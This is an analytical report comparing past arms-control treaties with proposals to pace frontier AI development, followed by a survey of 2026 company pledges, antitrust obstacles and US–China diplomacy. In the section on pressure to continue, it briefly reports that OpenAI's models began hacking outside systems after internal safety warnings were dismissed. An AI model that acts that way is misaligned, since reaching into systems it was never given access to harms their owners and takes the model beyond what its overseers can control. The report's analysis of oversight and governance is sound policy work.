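The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and total tonnage of the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build in yards that spies and journalists could watch. The British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new battleship, though it accepted that it might miss small excesses in tonnage. Japan and Italy built cruisers above the treaty's limit for that type, but this made little difference to the balance of power.

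The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so inspectors would have needed much more access. Britain resisted giving it because inspectors would have discovered how few military supplies the country had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The limits in the Washington Naval Treaty held for more than a decade. Japan, which resented its smaller quota, gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed two years later. While the limits were in force, navies put more money into cruisers, which the treaty restricted less than battleships.

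In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections that the Americans wanted. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements without inspections, one capping missile launchers and the other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, capping missile defences. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better spy satellites. Military missiles had also become easier to distinguish from space rockets. The two shared launch sites in the early 1960s, but by 1972 many missiles were in underground silos.

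SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union fitted several warheads to each missile and their arsenals kept growing. Satellites could still detect large violations. In 1983 they revealed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the ABM Treaty. The United States left that treaty in 2002 to build defences against other countries' missiles.

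The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites were not enough to verify compliance, because the missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The final treaty relied on narrower checks. At one Soviet factory, for example, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

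The Soviet position changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. This fits an argument from Vaynman's later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), that the uncertainty that comes with a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. A decade of failed talks is therefore weaker evidence against a future agreement than it appears, though negotiators cannot control when a new leader takes power.

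Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. Inspections ended as planned in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, and American intelligence later said Russia had probably begun developing it in the mid-2000s. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

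The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually so anxious to preserve a treaty that it is reluctant to act on violations. The INF case supports this, since five years passed between the accusation and the withdrawal. That delay was tolerable because the new missile added little to Russia's large arsenal. A response that slow would be useless against a breakout in AI if the response window is 12 months or less. But a violation does not cancel everything a treaty has achieved. An analysis of past agreements in War on the Rocks, an online magazine, concludes that people often misunderstand the effects of violations and that arms control is possible even when relations are tense.

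The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons. START ran its full term, and under its successor, New START, each side could count the warheads on the other's missiles under a soft cover that hid their design. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that the two governments extended New START for five years in February 2021. Inspections had stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Relations between the two governments had collapsed by then, which better inspections would not have prevented. Baker finds no widely accepted case of either country secretly keeping far more strategic weapons than these treaties allowed.

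### Nuclear inspectors

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, the first and most ambitious plan for controlling nuclear weapons. It offered to hand its nuclear technology to an international body that would run all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies, one of which concludes that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China could reasonably say the same of an agreement that froze AI development while American companies were ahead.

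The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed, partly because it required less of the strongest countries. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred the other members from acquiring any. Members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure it and monitor the sites with cameras and seals.

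Nuclear inspections worked well at declared sites and badly elsewhere. Baker reports that no country has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspection agreement. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency missed. Iraq worked in buildings next to declared ones and came close to building a bomb before its defeat in 1991 exposed the programme. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that few countries could build the whole chain of facilities alone.

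After Iraq, the IAEA began using powers it already had, such as sampling for traces of uranium. It also negotiated Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit a much wider range of sites at 24 hours' notice. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapon under such a protocol, and the agency detected some of its undeclared work. Detection can still be slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with protocols in force had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

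Baker counts seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only North Korea got them, after withdrawing in 2003. Inspectors found early on that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared, but a decade of diplomacy failed to stop its weapons programme.

The ban on nuclear tests has been easier to monitor because nuclear explosions are hard to hide. A network of about 300 sensor stations that pick up sound waves, tremors and airborne particles detected all six of North Korea's known tests, although the treaty that created the network has never come into force.

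### Germs, gases and refrigerants

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the countries responsible for administering the treaty, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that claimed to be doing civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

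Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American defence and commercial secrets at risk. Violations are hard to detect because laboratories are small, vaccine work resembles weapons work, and a stockpile can be regrown from a vial. Of all these agreements, the convention is the most similar to an attempt to control AI research.

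The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that inspectors can work with private industry. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants under rules that companies helped to shape to protect trade secrets. Members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, by 2023, but some members also cheated. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over its declared weapons, but international investigators later found that it had used sarin again in 2017. Britain blamed Russia for using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. No member has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

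The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Gan cites it as a precedent because nearly every country takes part. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, and from 1990 rich members paid poorer ones to switch. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, which gave them a reason to support the rules.

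Members report their own production, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they announced that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for about five years, and they soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. Locating the cheating took years, but the delay was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers over decades.

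### Pledges about software

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks to benefit its companies. No inspectors checked compliance, so the United States relied on its intelligence agencies and on companies that noticed intrusions. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, soon after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge.

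The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Intruders who stole an aircraft design broke the pledge if they gave the files to a manufacturer, but not if they gave them to an air force. Stolen model weights would raise the same difficulty, because both companies and armed forces could use them.

Governments have also spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write them. The conference did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

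This history counts against a popular alternative to slowing AI, in which states agree on restraints that benefit them whatever others do. Muhammad Amir proposes this in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, arguing that a pause needs trust that rivals lack. Amir's main example is human control over lethal force, because an army whose machines escalate without permission endangers itself. If that danger were enough to secure agreement, governments would probably not have needed 13 years to agree to start drafting one. An army that expects to lose by waiting for human approval has a reason to stop requiring it. Amir's other example, emergency communication between governments, looks easier because a hotline doesn't require anyone to give up a weapon.

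### How frontier AI compares

The more successful agreements share some conditions, although none had all of them.

| Agreement | Few parties | Visible objects | Shared danger | Cheap substitute | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Five | Yes | Ruinous spending | Other kinds of ship | Years |
| SALT, INF and START | Two | Mostly | Nuclear war | Remaining weapons | Months to years |
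| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | Declared sites only | More nuclear states | Protection by allies | Months to years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | Epidemics | Other weapons | Unclear |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No | Large stockpiles | Poison gas attacks | Other weapons | Varies |
| Montreal Protocol | No, but few producers | Gases in the air | Ozone loss | New chemicals | Years |
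| US–China cyber pledge | Two | No | Weak | None | Short |
| Frontier AI slowdown | Two at first | Large data centres | Disputed | Existing models | Months |

The number of parties is fairly favourable for an agreement on frontier AI, because the United States and China could start alone. Gan points out that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they have a lot at stake together. The Montreal Protocol suggests that universal membership can come later if a few producers control the supply, and TSMC's position in chips is at least as strong as any company's was in CFCs. But AI models, unlike CFCs, can be downloaded and copied, and open-weight models and cheaper training will increase the number of countries that an agreement needs to include.

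How visible a violation would be depends on what the agreement limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful results from AI in advance. This is a serious objection to limiting how capable or dangerous a model may be, but a less serious one to limiting compute, because inspectors can count chips. A large data centre is about as visible as a shipyard, but a team with a few dozen chips and a better algorithm would be hard to detect, much as a Soviet laboratory was.

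The most disputed question is whether the danger is shared. The American and Soviet leaders had seen Hiroshima and come close to war over Cuba. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites President John F. Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. Hatz finds that many scholars see no consensus that AI poses a shared danger. Without one, each government may fear its rival's AI more than losing control of its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests an easier place to begin. The superpowers remained enemies, but both wanted fewer nuclear states. The United States and China may likewise agree to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists before they agree to limit their own models.

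Substitutes made several of these treaties easier to join. President Richard Nixon could give up germ weapons in 1969 because the United States had nuclear ones, and manufacturers could replace CFCs and still make refrigerators. Under a slowdown agreement, countries would still have their existing models, which many businesses have barely begun to use, and specialised systems for work such as designing medicines. These are good substitutes for most civilian purposes, at least for a year or two, but not for a general who thinks the next model will decide a war. Pacing therefore requires a much smaller sacrifice than the MIRI treaty's halt.

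Frontier AI compares worst with the weapons covered by earlier treaties in how much time a country has to respond to a violation. A navy that discovered an illegal battleship had years to build its own, whereas the response window in Gan's main example is at most 12 months, and a copied model can be in use the same day. The best counterargument is that a rival still needs time to turn a better model into weapons, factories or an army that can use them. Nobody knows how long that would take, and AI that speeds up research would shorten it.

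There are too few agreements to calculate how much each of the five conditions matters. The clearest pattern is that governments tolerated imperfect inspections when cheating took a long time to give the cheater an advantage. The Washington treaty survived oversized cruisers, as the Montreal Protocol did years of illegal emissions. This favours an AI agreement that starts with wide margins. For example, the parties could stop development well before the level of AI they fear, so that a small violation would not be decisive.

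### Where the comparison breaks down

These are mostly famous agreements that governments managed to sign, so they make success look more common than it is. The record should also include the failed attempts to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, limits on air forces between the world wars, and a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Coe and Vaynman do include failures, and the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they chose the cases themselves, and they had much better access to American and British records than to Soviet ones. The record also understates the effect of treaties, because nobody can list the weapons that countries would have built without them.

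Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments ordered the battleships and missiles that earlier treaties limited. This difference is smaller than critics often suggest, because treaties have also covered private industry. Private companies made the CFCs that governments agreed to phase out, chemical-weapons inspectors visit private plants, and the IAEA inspects commercial reactors. But the chemical industry had other products to sell, while some AI companies depend almost entirely on building better models, so they would have more reason to lobby against an agreement or help their government evade it.

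A precedent for the copying of AI models is harder to find. Spies stole the design of the American atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium and build the weapon, which took until 1949. A thief with a model's weights needs only the chips to run it. Good protection against theft would force a rival to build its own model, which would make AI more like the older technologies.

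Negotiations are also slow compared with AI progress. The SALT I talks took two and a half years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls about 88-fold in that time, so a limit proposed on the first day would be badly out of date by the signing. The Washington conference took less than three months, and at the same rate the compute needed would fall by only about a third in that time. The conference moved quickly because the United States opened with specific numbers and the treaty needed no inspectors. Negotiators could also agree on a method for revising limits and fill in the numbers afterwards. Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a vote that binds everyone, without ratifying a new treaty.

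The same problem affects how an agreement ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveyed treaties including START, the ABM Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none set specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Many instead let a country leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, with six months' notice under START and three under New START. The paper recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. An open departure is easier to respond to than a secret one because the other side can begin restarting its own research the day it receives notice.

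Baker argues that nuclear history gives grounds for "qualified optimism" about verifying limits on very large training runs. The strongest inspection system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as countries already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less. Governments have also agreed to reveal information as sensitive as the locations of their nuclear missile bases.

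The evidence for this optimism is limited, because the strongest verification systems have faced at most a few known attempts to cheat. A system that catches only 37% of attempts would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. The count also excludes violations that nobody discovered. Uranium processing leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI.

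Baker's optimism also depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without revealing what the chips are computing, and on governments starting a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later. Neither preparation was in place by the end of 2026.

The second preparation matters because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors, moved on to all declared facilities, and started looking for secret ones only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected medium-range missiles before they allowed inspectors near their long-range ones. An AI agreement could start in the same way, with inspectors who count chips at a few declared data centres and enforce no limits. The IAEA's members had time to fix their system because the Gulf War happened to interrupt Iraq's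 programme. A secret AI project that got as far might be finished before anyone could improve the inspections.

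## What AI companies have done about slowing down

Private companies would have to carry out any slowdown that governments agreed to. The sacrifices these companies have made so far are better evidence of their incentives than their statements are, although a company can have several motives for making a sacrifice.

### The employees' statement and the replies to Amodei

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people have signed. Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. It does not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

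The statement's signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Notebookcheck, the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI organised it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies after it appeared.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, asked for much more than the 2026 statement does when it called on all AI companies to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). People who could order a pause support the 2026 statement, but their endorsement will constrain their companies only if somebody builds the tools and then uses them. In a comment attached to the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody in the race was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines,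 wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

OpenAI's public position changed considerably over the summer. In June, the day before Anthropic called for the option of a pause, OpenAI published a report arguing that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September, when Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and a slower pace, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. According to the Associated Press (AP) article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Altman saw no need to wait for legislation. He expected progress under pacing to remain rapid but be slower than it could be, because safety checks and monitoring have significant costs. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also trains frontier models, agreed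 that development needed to slow down, but neither he nor Altman specified a speed limit or a date.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies jointly committed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as President Trump, OpenAI's president, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company.

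The Accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and should make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

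The Accord has no legal force, and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company may "partner with" an auditor, who reports to that company's board. No layer empowers a regulator to act on a bad report or specifies a result that would require a company to stop training. Chinese developers are not parties to the Accord.

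Signing also required little change because the companies already followed several of the practices, as Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Existing controls had not prevented the Hugging Face breach. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. That seems fair, since companies that meet regularly to set safety standards could later discuss a common pace, if the law allowed it, and outside auditors could help check it.

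### What companies have given up

Anthropic has made the largest concessions. In September it committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and in October it agreed to an assessment by METR. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. Few companies would let an outsider publish that a process they call dangerous was under way. The disclosure was less awkward for Anthropic because it sold shares to the public that same month, and investors may welcome news that its models are improving faster.

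The measures that Anthropic announced on 30 November affect its own development more directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. It also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It moved staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In this case, slowing down helped strengthen cyber-defence because it freed staff to work on it.

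If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, a six-week delay now gives up as much improvement as a 12-week delay would have before. The actual loss is smaller, because researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use the improvements when the training run begins.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research delays that research by much less than 14 days, because the company can continue it with its previous model. If the new model would make the research 30% faster, researchers using the old model would do in 14 days what would take about 11 with the new one, so the wait would set them back about three days. If the new model would double their speed, the wait would set them back a week.

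Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that the critical stage of recursive self-improvement might last six generations of models. With one wait per generation, the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, whereas the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei recommends would total 12 to 18 months. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and a first small step, and may lengthen it.

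OpenAI decided not to sell shares to the public in 2026. In an interview reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026), Altman said that it would be an ill-advised moment to do so "given everything happening with safety". He also said that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. That is a sensible reason to stay private, but it was not the first one given. When a 2027 date for the listing emerged in June, the reported explanation was that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, according to *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026). By the end of September, according to Basu, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The delay therefore did not cut off OpenAI's funding, and there is no sign that it slowed the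 development of any model.

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It then published the weights, so users can try to train the missing knowledge back in. Still, Moonshot weakened its own product without being party to any agreement with American companies. This is modest evidence that Chinese developers will accept some loss of performance to limit misuse, but not that they would accept a slower pace.

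### The pressure to continue

AI companies were still racing on the day of the Accord. Basu reports that OpenAI unveiled a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent, while Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

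AI companies also kept launching new models. In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's pause in general releases must therefore have been short or started after that launch.

The companies' investment plans also suggest that they are not slowing down. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives planned capital spending for the year of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 according to Tom's Hardware. Data centres also run existing models and can serve safety research, so this spending does not commit the companies to a race. But they have to earn the money back, which is harder if their next models arrive late.

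Anthropic now also has public shareholders to satisfy. Its shares first sold at $83 and fell below that price in late November. On the morning it announced its new measures, they were up about 8% at $98.85. Investors did not obviously punish the six-week delay, but one morning's trading does not prove that they approve of restraint, and a six-month delay would be a harder test.

### Why rivals may not agree on a pace

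Companies have mostly acted one at a time, partly because American law makes it risky to act together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, including agreements to fix prices or limit output.

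A joint slowdown resembles an agreement to limit output. Suppose four companies that each release a model every three months agree to release one every six months. Customers wait longer for improvements, while each company can save on research without losing business to a faster rival, which is what a cartel would want. Felstead therefore thinks a court might condemn a coordinated pause without considering its purpose.

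Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that courts might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

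The legal risk grows as a pause becomes more reliable. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low, but companies have little confidence that their rivals will stop too. The companies could instead sign separate contracts with one auditor, who would run the tests and call the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. A formal pact with notification, verification and penalties would be the most reliable, but those terms would prove in court that an agreement existed.

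Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (AP, 2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. It also cites an OpenAI executive's confirmation that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law, and the complaint uses this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. It does not allege that their safety concerns are fake. Whatever its merits, the suit gives companies a reason to say less to each other,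 so the absence of a joint limit on the pace of AI development is not good evidence that they don't want one.

Government permission could remove much of this antitrust risk, depending on its form. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance that treats some safety pauses under the rule of reason, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could pass an exemption. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A treaty that governments enforced through such laws would have the same advantage, so competition law is much less of an obstacle to an agreement between states than to a pact between companies.

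AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies are protecting themselves from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). One position in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's debate *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is that companies need no exemption because existing principles can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

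AI companies have an easier path to cooperating on security than to agreeing to slow down. Just Security describes a bipartisan bill that would protect companies working together on AI security risks, including attempts to copy their models by distillation. The bill builds on a 2015 precedent for cooperation on cybersecurity. If it passed, rivals would face less legal risk in defending their models together than in agreeing to slow development.

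### The charge of self-interest

A company leading a race has a reason to want everyone to slow down, since a freeze would preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's fears are genuine but come second to commercial ambition. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for pacing, and that it was not worried enough to delay its share sale. Amodei's proposals would also make rivals adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. Karpf would rather have government set the rules, and cites Lina Khan's argument that the FTC could do much more to hold the industry liable for harm.

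Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised a related objection in response to Amodei's essay. He argued that a handful of powerful companies in one country, protected by a waiver from competition law, would agree on standards and speed limits that affect everyone else.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. On this account, a leading company can start a "Race to the Top", in which recruits choose it for its safety practices and tell its competitors so, and the competitors then copy those practices. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. He also objects that a company that stays ahead to set an example makes the others race faster towards superintelligence.

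A freeze that binds every company protects the leading one if its rivals are catching up by copying it. But if AI is speeding up AI research, the leader's advantage may be growing, and it would give up the most by stopping. METR's finding makes the second case more plausible for Anthropic than it was a year earlier. Anthropic's delays are also less open to the charge of self-interest than its proposals for legislation, because no rival has to match the delays.

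A proposal also isn't wrong just because its backers are self-interested. Chemical companies' self-interest helped the Montreal Protocol, and an AI agreement would likewise be easier to keep if the strongest companies expected to do well under it. But Gomez's objection is a good reason not to let those companies write the agreement.

### Telling a sincere offer from a convenient one

An offer to slow down is convincing if only a company that meant it would make it. That depends on what the company gives up, whether outsiders can check that it is keeping its word, and how easily it can change its mind.

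| Act | What it gives up | Who can check | How easily it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the Accord | Almost nothing | Auditors whom each company chooses | At any time |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Some secrecy | METR, within limits on what it may publish | Anthropic can end their access |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | Evaluators inside the company | Training can start in January |
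| OpenAI's later share sale | Little, while private money is available | Anyone | OpenAI can go public in 2027 |
| Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Anyone who downloads the model | Users can try to retrain it |

Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who complains that Anthropic can revoke the authority of the evaluator METR whenever it likes. Karpf compares METR's position to that of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. Bank supervisors can stay even if the bank wants them to leave, because the law puts them there. Anthropic would make a much stronger offer if it signed a contract that it could not cancel after a bad report, and let the evaluators decide what to publish.

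Anthropic recommends a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold even though it expects the rule to put a heavier burden on it than on its rivals.

Companies can also be judged by whether they keep promises to stop under conditions named in advance. OpenAI has pledged in its safety policy to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it can build better controls. The company itself decides whether that level has been reached, which makes the pledge much weaker. Several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face breach may have been critical under the policy. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it, but as of late July it had not confirmed whether the breach met the condition for a pause.

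Anthropic's promise to extend its delay has the same weakness, because Anthropic itself will judge whether its security is good enough. If it is still dissatisfied in January, it will have to choose between extending the delay as promised and starting a training run its shareholders are waiting for, while its rivals remain free to start theirs.

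## What governments have done and what voters want

Only governments can impose a slowdown on every company, and the US and Chinese governments matter most because most frontier developers are based in their countries. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but not to slow development.

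### Three summits

The United States and China had little earlier diplomacy on AI to build on. Their officials held only one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Xi was due in Washington in September. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two countries' negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the Washington visit.

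The AI talks are still linked to trade, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has done much of the work of explaining them to the public. The link gives negotiators more to exchange, since China wants chips and the United States wants rare earths, but it also means a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Trump lowered expectations before the September summit. He wrote that he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence (SI)" exactly where it was and that China did too, according to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). SI is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so an American document about SI may not be about AI that is smarter than people.

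The US–China summit on 24 September produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one refers to AI and the American one to SI. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw these working-level arrangements as an attempt to make relations less dependent on the two leaders.

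On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that the next round of the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent as saying afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military operation. Trump went further on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026).

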